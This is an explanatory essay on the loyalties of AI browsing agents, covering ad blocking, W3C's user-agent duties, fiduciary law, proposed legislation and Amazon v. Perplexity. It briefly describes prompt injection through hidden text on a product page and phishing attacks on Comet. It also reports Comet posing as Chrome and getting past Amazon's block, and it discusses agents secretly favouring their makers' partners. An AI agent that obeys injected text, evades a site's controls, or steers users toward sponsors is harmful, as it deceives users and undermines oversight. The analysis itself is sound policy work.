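# Whose interests a browsing agent serves when users, publishers and platforms conflict

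## How ad blockers and browsing agents stand between users and websites

A browsing agent is AI software that reads web pages and clicks, fills in forms or buys things on them when a person tells it to. Engineers class it as a user agent, which is software that interacts with websites on a person's behalf, usually a web browser. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, extends the term to AI systems that carry out actions for a user. Ad blockers, which stop advertisements from loading or hide them, have also stood between users and websites for more than twenty years, and website owners have fought them for most of that time.

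Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest pack of twelve AA batteries on a large shopping site. The first two results, at $14 and $12, are sponsored listings, whose sellers paid the shop for the position. The cheapest pack costs $9 and is listed sixth. The user wants the $9 pack and would rather not look at the page. The shop earns something on any sale, but it also earns from sponsored listings and would like its customers to look around. The seller of the $14 pack paid for a chance to persuade a person, and loses that chance when an agent selects only by price.

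A browsing agent's maker wants users to be satisfied enough to keep subscribing, but it may also want good relations with online shops, or money from them. Google, for example, both sells advertising and makes a browsing agent. According to its *The new era of browsing*, Google developed a shopping standard for agents with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target.

These interests don't always conflict. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay by a former Mozilla employee who openly sides with users, acknowledges that a sponsored product may be the one the customer would have bought anyway. But the essay argues that the customer would still do better if the shop ranked products by their likely appeal to that customer.

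### How a page loads, and what an ad blocker does to it

When the user opens the shop's site, the browser requests a file of text and code from the shop's server. That file links to others, including pictures, style sheets that set the layout, and scripts, which are small programs the browser runs. The browser requests these too, often from other companies' servers. It then assembles the page on the user's machine, so software on that machine can change the page.

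Advertising usually reaches a news page through a separate request. The page contains an empty box and a script from an advertising company. While the page loads, the script contacts that company's servers, advertisers bid for the box in an automatic auction, and the browser fetches the winning advertisement from another address. An online shop's server, by contrast, picks sponsored listings from the shop's own catalogue and sends them with the ordinary results, in nearly the same layout.

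An ad blocker works from filter lists, which are text files of many thousands of rules. Volunteers maintain the best-known list, EasyList. Many of the rules name a web address to block. Before the browser sends a request, the ad blocker checks the request's address against the list and cancels the request if it matches, so the advertisement never reaches the device. This removes most banners from a news page, but it doesn't remove sponsored listings in an online shop, because they come from the same address as the rest of the shop.

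To hide a shop's sponsored listings, an ad blocker's list needs a hiding rule, which names a part of the page (say, every box that the shop's code labels "sponsored-result") and tells the browser not to display it. The listing still reaches the device, but the user doesn't see it. Lists can also include exceptions that let particular advertisements through. Some ad blocker makers have charged large companies for these exceptions, a practice called paid whitelisting.

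Site owners can lock out visitors who block ads. A script on the page checks whether the ad box has loaded, and if it hasn't, the visitor sees a notice instead of the article. Plagiarism Today's *Agentic Browsers Could Ruin the Open Internet* traces the contest back to the 1990s, when the hosting site Tripod introduced the pop-up ad and users began installing pop-up blockers. Adblock Plus followed in 2006 and brought ad blocking to a mass audience. YouTube has been among the most aggressive sites in fighting ad blocking, and its owner, Google, has also changed its Chrome browser's extension system in a way that makes ad blocking harder. Google therefore had interests as both a site owner and a browser maker well before it had a browsing agent.

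### What happens when an agent buys the batteries

A browsing agent adds control software and an AI model to an ordinary browser engine, the part of a browser that fetches and draws pages. The control software, called a harness, usually has a chat box for the user. In most products, the model runs on servers belonging to the product's maker or the model's supplier.

The user types the request for batteries. The control software sends it to the model with the maker's standing instructions and a list of available actions, such as opening an address, clicking or typing. The model sends back a command to open the shop's site and search for AA batteries. The browser engine carries it out, requesting the page from the shop's server as it would if the user had typed the search.

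The control software then sends the model the page's text, a screenshot or both. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes the permissions a user must grant the extension, including one to read the text of web pages and another to click buttons, type and take screenshots. The model compares the prices it has received and returns the next instruction, which is to click on the sixth result. These steps repeat until the pack is in the cart.

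Most agent makers want a human involved at that point. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand the task back to the user to make the final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

To buy anything, the agent needs access to the user's account, which it gets through cookies. When a user signs in, the shop's server sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, so the server recognizes the account without asking for the password again. An agent working in the user's own browser sends the same cookie, and the model doesn't have to see the cookie or the password. The agent therefore looks very much like the customer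 to the server. Perplexity's Comet browser also identifies itself to websites as Chrome, as do the browsers Vivaldi and, much of the time, Brave, according to Educated Guesswork.

Accounts differ on what user data the Comet browser sends to its maker, Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group and four other organizations filed in support of Perplexity in Amazon v. Perplexity, Amazon's suit over Comet, describes a fairly narrow flow. It says Comet's assistant may send Perplexity the user's instructions, information about the page on screen and any browsing history that might be relevant, while passwords stay on the device. Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026) summarizes a class action from late 2026 in which users allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address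 of every page they visit, even when the browsing-history setting is off and they have never opened the assistant. An ad blocker has no comparable need to send pages anywhere, since it can match addresses against its list on the device.

Using a language model also gives other parties a way to influence the purchase. The model receives the user's request, the maker's instructions and the text of the page as one stream, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. The seller of the $14 pack could hide a sentence in a product photo telling the agent that the customer now prefers the premium brand. This is called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel that persuades an agent to book a suite, and reports that no complete defense exists.

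The maker can steer the agent more easily because it writes the standing instructions, and nothing in the design prevents it from adding a line that favors a partner's products. Someone who uses an ad blocker can switch it off to see what it removed, but the user who asked an agent for batteries would have to repeat the search by hand to find out whether the pack in the cart was the cheapest.

### Local agents, cloud agents and crawlers

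A local agent contacts websites from the user's device, and a cloud agent contacts them from the maker's servers. Where the model runs doesn't determine which type an agent is. Chrome's agent, auto browse, is local, although press descriptions of it differ. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, calls it a cloud-based tool. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered 'auto browse' with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains more precisely that the model is in the cloud but the clicking and scrolling happen on the user's device. The sites the agent visits also appear in the user's Chrome history.

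ChatGPT's cloud browser, by contrast, runs on a separate computer and keeps its own cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It can't access the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins in the user's browser. The user therefore has to sign in to the battery shop again, through a form that hides the password from the model, but the task continues after the user shuts the laptop.

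A shop can block a cloud agent more easily than a local one. A cloud agent's requests come from its maker's machines, which the shop can learn to recognize and refuse. OpenAI warns users that a site that works in their own browser may block its cloud browser, and it publishes instructions for site owners who want to allow it. A local agent's requests come from the customer's home connection with the customer's cookie. To block them, the shop has to find some other sign that software is clicking, and it risks turning away real customers when it guesses wrong.

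Crawlers differ from browsing agents, though site owners' complaints often conflate the two. A crawler collects a site's pages in bulk to build a search index or train an AI model, with no particular person waiting for them, whereas the agent fetches the battery page because one customer wants batteries. Educated Guesswork contrasts Comet in this respect with SerpAPI, a company that Google and Reddit have sued for collecting search results at scale while, they allege, disguising its traffic as that of ordinary users.

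The maker of a browsing agent could keep the pages that its users' agents fetch and train a model on them. It could also send its own requests through users' browsers without any user asking for them. Educated Guesswork doesn't accuse Perplexity of sending such requests, but because they are possible, a request from a user's computer doesn't prove that the user wanted it.

### The products in late 2026

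Browsing agents have moved into software that people already had, although in 2025 they seemed likely to arrive as new browsers. OpenAI launched one such browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and announced nine months later that its last day would be August 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) attributes the failure to the format, since Chrome already had more than 71% of the world market and few people wanted to switch.

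OpenAI now offers three versions of its browsing agent: a cloud browser, which comes with the higher paid plans; a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, which keeps its own cookies; and an extension that works in the user's regular Chrome with existing sign-ins. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes the extension's October update. In Chat mode, the extension reads the open tabs, and in Work mode it can also fill in forms, send messages and download files.

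Google's auto browse compares products, fills shopping carts, applies discount codes and makes reservations. With permission, it can sign in to sites using Google's password manager. It appeared on desktop in January 2026 and on Android in May. McNeal reports that Google extended it in December to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, available to paying subscribers, reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and can repeat a task on a schedule.

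Nopanen (2026), in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, tested Microsoft's agent for offices and found that, once an administrator has switched the feature on, it opens a hidden tab in the Edge browser and works there with the employee's own sign-ins. By November it was generally available to business customers. The same version of Edge has a feature called Remix, which 快科技's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes. Users describe a change to a page in plain words, such as removing unwanted elements, and Edge saves it for the next visit, much like an ad blocker's hiding rule but without a filter list.

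Comet still exists but has lost momentum. Perplexity was updating the iPhone version in October 2026, but a month earlier it had put control of web pages, the browser's central feature, behind paid credits, which annoyed existing subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). Dia, another AI browser from 2025, has turned to business customers. Amazon objects to Comet in its own store, but by November 2025 it had an agent that did similar things on other companies' websites, according to Plagiarism Today.

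### Three answers

There are three main views about whom this software should serve. The first, which W3C's draft adopts, is that an agent must put its user's interests above everyone else's, including its maker's, so it buys the $9 pack whatever the shop or the sponsor would prefer. The second, held by Amazon and other site owners, is that whoever runs a website may set the terms of entry, and so may require an agent to identify itself or stay out. The third is that an agent should honor a bargain between user and site by getting the user what the site offers and keeping any promise the user made in return.

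## The view that the agent must put its user first

Browser engineers held this view long before anyone built a browsing agent, and their standards bodies have put it in writing several times. Nottingham gave the best-known version in *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), published in August 2020 for the Internet Architecture Board. The board advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules that let computers exchange data. Nottingham argues that the IETF should favor end users when their interests conflict with those of network operators, equipment sellers, governments or anyone else. The document carries the board's consensus, but it isn't a standard, and no browser maker has to follow it.

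Nottingham argues for browsers on grounds of safety and competition. Without a browser, a person would have to run each service's own program and trust it with everything on the computer, whereas a browser gives a site only limited access. Because standards define the browser's role, several companies can make one and users can switch easily, which gives makers a reason to care what users need. Nottingham, who has elsewhere described browsers as negotiators between users and sites, admits that a few browsers cannot perfectly represent such a varied public.

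W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) puts users' needs first, followed by those of people who write web pages, browser makers and specification writers, with theoretical purity last. W3C adds that the order isn't absolute, since features that page writers find hard to use can also leave readers worse off. Like Nottingham, W3C is addressing the engineers who design the web's common features, so its ranking doesn't settle whether a customer may skip a particular shop's sponsored listings.

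In its vision for the web, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lets site authors decide how a page looks by default but gives the individual the final say. Under this view, people may change colors they can't read, use a screen reader without asking the site first, and block trackers they dislike.

Dash (2013), in *The Case for User Agent Extremism*, argued that software acting for a user may do anything to the content that person views, including stripping out the advertisements or printing everything upside down. He wanted public policy to require that browsers come "unlocked", a term then used for phones. He wrote the essay because he expected browsers to restrict users instead. Google had just removed Adblock Plus from its Android store, and Google, Apple and Microsoft all had advertising businesses and wanted to please media companies. He predicted that browsers would start letting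 sites disable printing or sharing, and that browser makers would market each restriction as a feature.

Dash and Mozilla defended control over how a page looks. A browsing agent also places orders, and W3C's 2026 note on user agents takes this into account.

### The duties in W3C's note

W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of new web features, published its draft on August 24, 2026, and the finished version, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), on October 22. Both texts are the group's own opinion, and neither W3C nor its member organizations have endorsed them. One of the editors works for Google.

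W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025) is an older document with more standing, because W3C and its members endorsed it. It requires a user agent to be loyal to its user, even against the company that made the agent. But it is about personal data, and W3C's members have not agreed to anything comparable about shopping or sponsored results.

The 2026 note sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection means that visiting a page should be safe, and that the software should reveal no more to websites than the user would want. A shopping agent, for example, would presumably have to withhold the customer's address until there was an order to deliver. The software should also help the user avoid deception.

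Honesty means telling the user what the software is doing and what is likely to follow. In October the group added that software acting in ways the user can't readily observe should show which sources it relied on, what it did and how that turned out. Under this passage, which fits AI agents closely, the agent that bought the $9 batteries would have to show its user which packs it had compared. Neither version includes a duty to be honest with websites, and a maker could even cite the duty of protection as a reason not to tell them that software is doing the clicking.

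Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including the maker's. The group wrote in August that a user agent "must" do this, and in October changed the wording to say that it does. A loyal user agent also doesn't obstruct users who want to switch to a competitor, and lets them take their passwords, bookmarks and history with them. The October version extends loyalty to the maker's conduct in standards bodies, where users often have no one representing them.

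The group qualified the duty of loyalty in two ways, the first of which concerns payment. Under W3C's August draft, a user agent could collect payment and still be loyal if the payment was fair and agreed in advance. The October version drops both conditions. Under it, collecting payment doesn't change whom the software owes loyalty to, even if the user accepted the arrangement passively, as with a browser preinstalled on a phone. If a battery seller secretly paid the agent's maker a commission, the August wording would have let the user object to the payment itself. Under the October wording, the user would have to show that the agent favored the seller or hid something it should have disclosed.

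The other qualification is that a user agent may help its user make a credible commitment to a site to get the site's services, and it isn't disloyal for the agent to hold the user to that commitment. In October the group added that the commitment may restrict only what the user does with those services, and that the user must remain free to give up the service and clear their data.

The group's example is Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), the copy-protection system for video in browsers. Around 2012, browser makers feared that film owners would keep their films off the web because they couldn't rely on viewers' promises not to copy them. The browser makers agreed to build in protection, so browsers now won't help their users copy a film. According to W3C, a browser that does this can still be loyal to its user, because the restriction covers only the film the user chose to watch, and without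 it the user might not have got the film.

The group acknowledges that many people think EME was a mistake. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*, objects that it blocks tools that would adapt video for color-blind viewers or remove flashes that can trigger seizures. It also forces anyone who wants to ship a full browser to buy a license from one of a few companies. The group answers that a maker who bargains badly for its users has been disloyal only if it wasn't putting them first. But Doctorow accuses W3C of exactly that, saying it sided with its largest members over the objections of user groups and smaller firms. If loyalty depends on the maker's intentions, an outsider will find a breach very hard to prove.

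### The argument and where it is weak

The case for putting the user first usually runs as follows:

1. The user's own device assembles and displays the page.
2. The user chooses the software that does this.
3. Software that serves somebody else fails the person relying on it.
4. So when the user and the website want different things, the user's instructions prevail.

A website loses control of a page once it has sent it, and Educated Guesswork regards an agent that ignores sponsored listings as one more browser feature that relies on this. The premise fits a cloud agent less well. Even a local agent's maker can change the model or its instructions remotely, so running the software on the user's laptop doesn't show that the user controls it.

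Buying is harder to defend on this view, because the freedoms on Dash's list all concern how content looks. Turning a page black and white affects only the reader, while an order results in a charge and a delivery. A defender can answer that the customer was entitled to place the order anyway and only had the agent do the clicking. I think most people would find that persuasive, but it relies on the customer's right to delegate a task, which doesn't depend on where the page is displayed.

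Users sometimes choose their software. Educated Guesswork points out that people who install Comet and send it to Amazon do so deliberately. But someone who has used Chrome for ten years never picked its agent over a rival. At work, the employer may choose the software, but W3C still treats the employee as the user for privacy purposes. The software may report to an administrator only what is necessary to enforce reasonable rules, and the employee must know about the reporting. Users' choices also push makers to serve them well only if users can tell good service from bad, which they seldom can with an agent's purchases.

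The claim that software with divided loyalties fails its user draws on a distinction in Robin Berjon's paper on the fiduciary duties of user agents. In Pluralistic's account of the paper, a clumsy agent fails its user by mistake, whereas a faithless one does so because its maker designed it to serve someone else. Berjon co-edited the *Privacy Principles* and worked at The New York Times until 2022, so he also knows the publishers' side.

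W3C's privacy document treats conduct that potentially conflicts with the user's interest as disloyal, even if it comes with something useful. A skeptic can object that software often serves two parties without hurting either, as when a sponsored product is also the cheapest. But the strict rule makes sense where users can't check the result, since they would otherwise have to take the maker's word that the two interests coincided.

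Even so, other people's interests may count under a rule against betraying the user. In RFC 8890, Nottingham defines end users broadly enough to include sellers and publishers, and advises engineers to minimize the harm when different end users' needs conflict. By that definition, a person who runs a small recipe site is an end user, and so is the reader whose agent skips the advertisements that fund it. The RFC therefore gives the reader's interests less priority over the site owner's than its title suggests.

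The view concludes that the user's instructions prevail, but the documents mostly refer to the user's interests, which can differ from those instructions. A browser that refuses to open a site with a faulty security certificate disobeys its user for the user's own good. W3C would even prevent people from consenting to permanent monitoring of their behavior. Doctorow wants the software to explain the danger and then let the user overrule it. He concedes that security specialists dislike this approach, because a scammer who can persuade a victim to send money can also persuade the victim to override the warning.

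The larger gap in the user-first view concerns conflicts between the user and the website. The view requires the agent to take the user's side, but it doesn't specify what the user is entitled to.

### What a legal duty would add

A maker that ignores W3C's note faces no penalty. The law is stricter with people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the common law treats every agency relationship as fiduciary, which means the agent must put the client's interests first. Courts don't examine the facts of each relationship to decide whether this duty applies.

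The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, requires an agent to act loyally for the client's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a material benefit from third parties through the work, or exploit the client's confidential information, unless the client agrees after learning the relevant facts. Suppose a personal shopper buys batteries for a client and accepts a dollar from the seller without the client's consent. The shopper has breached the duty even if the client is happy with the batteries, and the client can ordinarily claim the dollar.

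A rule like that would suit browsing agents, whose users can rarely prove a loss, but it doesn't automatically apply to them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, points out that the law treats software as a tool of the person using it. Software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to treat the maker as the user's agent, because agency requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. The brief therefore uses agency law as a template and recommends that legislators impose the duty on the companies that develop and supply agents.

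Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, made a similar proposal for companies that collect personal data. He would treat them as "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty toward the people who depend on them, and the duties would follow the data when a company passed it on. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) bases its proposal on the ban on self-dealing that already applies to lawyers, guardians and company directors. Berjon applies the idea to browsers. He says a browser with such a duty would block tracking without waiting for the user to ask, and a legal mandate could make up for weak enforcement of Europe's privacy rules.

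The best-known objection comes from the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen. Most large American technology companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that if a company earns its money by exploiting what it knows about users, its directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, lists a second, more practical objection, that large technology companies are too self-interested to be loyal.

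Tuch rejects both. In an essay of the same title for the LPE Project, a law and political economy blog, he observes that the corporate-law argument, if sound, would also undermine fiduciary rules in other industries. Hospitals and investment firms have shareholders too, but the duties these companies owe patients and clients sometimes override those they owe investors, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statute that protected users would limit what shareholders could demand.

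That answers much of the legal objection but not the practical one. A company funded by subscriptions can obey a duty of loyalty and keep its business, but one funded by advertising would have to give up revenue every time it obeyed, and regulators rarely see the transactions involved.

Browsing agents may fit the fiduciary model better than social networks did. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that Balkin's proposal never took hold because platforms lacked a defined purpose and users didn't really delegate anything to them. Someone who tells an agent to buy batteries gives it a purpose and delegates a task. Judging the agent's choice can still be hard. LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* finds it easy to extend fiduciary duties to data that people entrust to a platform, but harder to extend them to recommendations. Anyone can check whether an agent found the cheapest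 pack of twelve batteries, but if the instruction was to book a good hotel, the agent's maker could defend almost any choice.

### Proposals for loyal AI agents

Several proposals from the past two years address AI agents directly. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that today's AI agents can't fulfill four duties from agency law: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents should have fiduciary duties because people confide in them about health and money much as they would in a doctor or an investment manager. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, written for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) presents a method for testing what he calls "observable contractual loyalty", along with a dataset and results. Such tests would help with any of these proposals, because someone has to detect when an agent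 buys the wrong product without telling its user.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for a company that provides an agent. The company would have to disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent. It could not steer users toward its own or its partners' products in ways that materially hurt them. It would need informed consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, including advertising and model training. It would also need the user's approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough because the user may never see the options the agent passed over. They would start with healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist, so the rules might not cover the battery purchase at first.

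US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a wider duty. His office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would forbid an agent to manage a user's online purchases or accounts in any way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling, and it would have to keep records of its actions for the user to inspect. Users could not waive these protections. The ban on waivers goes well beyond the *Restatement*, which allows an informed client to consent to a conflict of interest, and beyond any voluntary promise a maker gives about advertising.

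Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the proposal as a ban on double agents. She thinks independent agents could find people better deals and counter the power of large platforms, but she also sees a danger that platforms will use agents to control what people do. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

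The firm expects the duties to push makers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. It also finds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a purchase, or who pays when an agent misreads an instruction or a seller tricks it with hidden text.

### What loyalty does not permit

Human agents only have to obey lawful instructions. Under the *Restatement*, an agent who wrongs a third party is personally liable, even if the client ordered it. A personal shopper who lies to a wholesaler to get a trade discount can't use loyalty to the client as a defense. The same limit would apply to a company that owed its users a fiduciary duty, so the maker of a browsing agent can't establish the agent's right to use a website just by showing that it is loyal to its user.

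Warner's draft would separately require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to open an interface to agents on fair terms. An agent would get no more access than its user has, and platforms could set security standards, charge reasonable fees for heavy use and turn away any agent whose provider hadn't registered with the Federal Trade Commission. Even people who run an agent only for themselves would have to register, which is very different from Mozilla's idea that users need not ask permission.

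Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill contemplates a separate access channel for agents and doesn't address software that controls the user's own browser and interacts with the platform as the user. Comet works this way, and Amazon complains that it never agreed to give Comet access.

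## The view that website owners may set the terms of entry

Amazon sued Perplexity over the Comet browser on November 4, 2025. In its complaint, Amazon calls Perplexity an intruder and argues that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Many site owners agree. They pay for the servers and deal with the fraud, and they think a website should be able to turn people away as a shop can.

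Owners tend to run four different claims together. They claim a right to payment, usually through advertising, a right to control how their pages look, a right to know when a visitor is software, and a right to refuse entry. If the law recognized these rights, they would have very different effects on software that people already use:

| Right claimed | Ad blockers | Screen readers | Translation tools |
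|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through advertising | Forbids them | Allows them if the ads stay | Allows them if the ads stay |
| Control of presentation | Forbids them | Forbids them | Forbids them |
| Knowing that a visitor is software | Allows them, since a person is still browsing | Allows them | Allows them |
| Refusing entry | Owner decides | Owner decides, within disability law | Owner decides |

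### Payment in attention

A newspaper that puts an article online for free expects to pay the reporter with revenue from the advertisements beside it. On this view, the reader gives attention to the advertisements in exchange for the article, and a reader who blocks them takes the article without giving anything in return. Axel Springer, which publishes the German newspapers Bild and Die Welt, sued Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, to defend this way of funding journalism.

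Axel Springer lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice on April 19, 2018. The German newspaper publishers' association (BDZV) responded the same day in *Adblocker* (2018), in which its chief executive, Dietmar Wolff, warned that the ruling massively endangered all funding of online journalism through digital advertising. He also objected to paid whitelisting because it would let ad blocker makers take over the advertising business while media companies did all the work. Axel Springer announced a constitutional complaint and has also sued Eyeo for copyright infringement.

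Wolff warns of a harm, but a harm alone doesn't establish a right. Free classified-advertising sites also took income from newspapers, and newspapers had no right to stop them. His objection to whitelisting is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the conduct of Eyeo, the ad blocker's maker. Someone could agree that Eyeo shouldn't profit from publishers' pages and still think readers may block ads.

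When an ad blocker stops an advertisement from loading, the advertiser usually has no view to pay for. A local browsing agent, however, may load the whole page, advertisements included, with nobody looking at it. The advertiser might then pay the publisher for an advertisement that no person saw. News/Media Alliance (2026), a group representing more than 2,200 American publishers, raised this concern in a brief supporting Amazon, arguing that disguised bots can distort the counts of views, clicks and purchases on which advertising markets depend.

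An online shop has a weaker claim to its customers' attention, since it also takes their money. Amazon has mostly argued instead that Comet gives Amazon's customers a worse experience.

### Control over what the customer sees

Four days before the lawsuit, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), sent Perplexity the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*. He said Amazon had spent billions of dollars on a store that helps customers find products using reviews, prices, delivery speeds, return rates and their own shopping history. He wrote that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer already had coming. The last complaint is specific, and a shopper could well lose out without that option.

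Kaba's account of how Amazon guides customers leaves out sponsored listings, which give Amazon its own interest in what customers see. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Both companies may be right about each other. But a customer who gets slow delivery through Comet can stop using it, whereas if Amazon had a right to control presentation, customers would have to see the sponsored listings along with the useful recommendations.

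Without an agent, customers have few ways to see Amazon's catalogue arranged differently. Educated Guesswork notes that Amazon lets its affiliates query the catalogue with programs, but forbids them to build an app that imitates Amazon's own. An agent gets around this restriction by reading the ordinary web page.

A right to control presentation would also apply well beyond shopping. It could cover screen readers, which turn the page into speech and discard the layout, and translation tools, which replace nearly every word the owner wrote. As Educated Guesswork points out, a site could use Amazon's reasoning to ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of Brave, a browser with ad blocking built in.

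Owners could answer that they would make exceptions for accessibility, but a browsing agent can be an accessibility tool too. A blind customer might find it easier to ask Comet for batteries than to listen to a screen reader work through a crowded results page. If owners made an exception for this customer, they would find it hard to deny one to everyone else.

### Comet's identification as Chrome

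Amazon's argument is stronger when it asks only to know that software is acting in a customer's account. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks the agent, the shop may have to deal with the unwanted order and refund. Kaba cites press reports of "CometJacking", an attack in which one click could make Comet's assistant steal data. He also cites a security test in which Comet followed a phishing email to a malicious site and asked the user for bank credentials. He argues that if agents identified themselves, Amazon could monitor them and restrict those that put customers at risk.

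Educated Guesswork argues that security alone probably doesn't explain the lawsuit. An attacker who controlled a Comet user's Amazon account could do no more harm than one who exploited a serious flaw in an ordinary browser, and browser makers fix such flaws in almost every release. But that comparison is a little too favorable to Comet, because a browser maker can usually patch a reported flaw, which isn't true of prompt injection.

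Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet existed. In November 2024, according to Kaba, a Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet's assistant using customers' own accounts and identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to disclose the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Amazon claims it warned Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Press Gazette.

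Comet identified itself as Chrome in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends with each request to tell the site what it is. These strings have been misleading for decades. Educated Guesswork shows that Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, because sites search the string for familiar names and may withhold features from a browser they don't recognize. A new browser that gives its real name risks getting a broken page. Comet uses the same underlying code as Chrome, so it had the usual reason to send Chrome's string, which is to avoid broken pages.

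But this history doesn't explain why Perplexity wouldn't disclose the assistant. A browser can use Chrome's user-agent string to get a working page and still add a few words when software is doing the clicking, which is roughly what Amazon's terms require. Perplexity says Amazon would use the label against it. Its appeal brief, as summarized in PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, alleges that Amazon's true motive is to identify the assistant and block it.

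That fear was reasonable, since Amazon's terms allow the company to refuse even an agent that identifies itself. A label does the user no harm if the site only uses it to check orders more carefully, but if the site blocks every labeled agent, the user can no longer use one there. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore be much easier to defend if it also limited what site owners could do with that information.

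### Who may let an agent in

An owner with a full right to refuse entry can also enforce the other three claims by turning away anyone who blocks ads, changes the layout or hides an agent. Sites already lock out people who use ad blockers, and few people dispute that sites may try. People disagree about whether the law should support the owner when the lock-out fails.

The News/Media Alliance argues that permission to enter a password-protected site comes from its owner, so a subscriber may log in but can't pass that access on to a company the owner has told to stay away. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supports this position. It warns that any company operating an agent could otherwise exploit a platform's password-protected systems without being accountable to the platform, according to MLex's *Perplexity not authorized to access Amazon, software group tells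 US court* (2026).

In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shops there. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against what agents might do (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes Amazon's example of a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the purchase, so in Amazon's view the user never decided to visit Amazon.

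The example is good, but it covers only vague instructions. Someone who tells Comet to find batteries on Amazon has plainly decided to go there. The court refused to rehear the case in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The software association's second brief makes what may be the owners' most important point. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the brief argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. Google already makes its users responsible for what its agent does. If only the user counts as entering the website, a maker could control how the agent behaves and still leave the customer and the shop to argue over a bad order. However, a law that made the maker pay for the agent's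 mistakes would address this problem more directly, without giving owners a right to exclude agents.

Some of the owners' factual claims about who enters the site are weaker. The News/Media Alliance says Comet's agent runs on Perplexity's servers and obtains information from Amazon's servers. But PPC Land reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon.com, because the data goes to the user's browser first.

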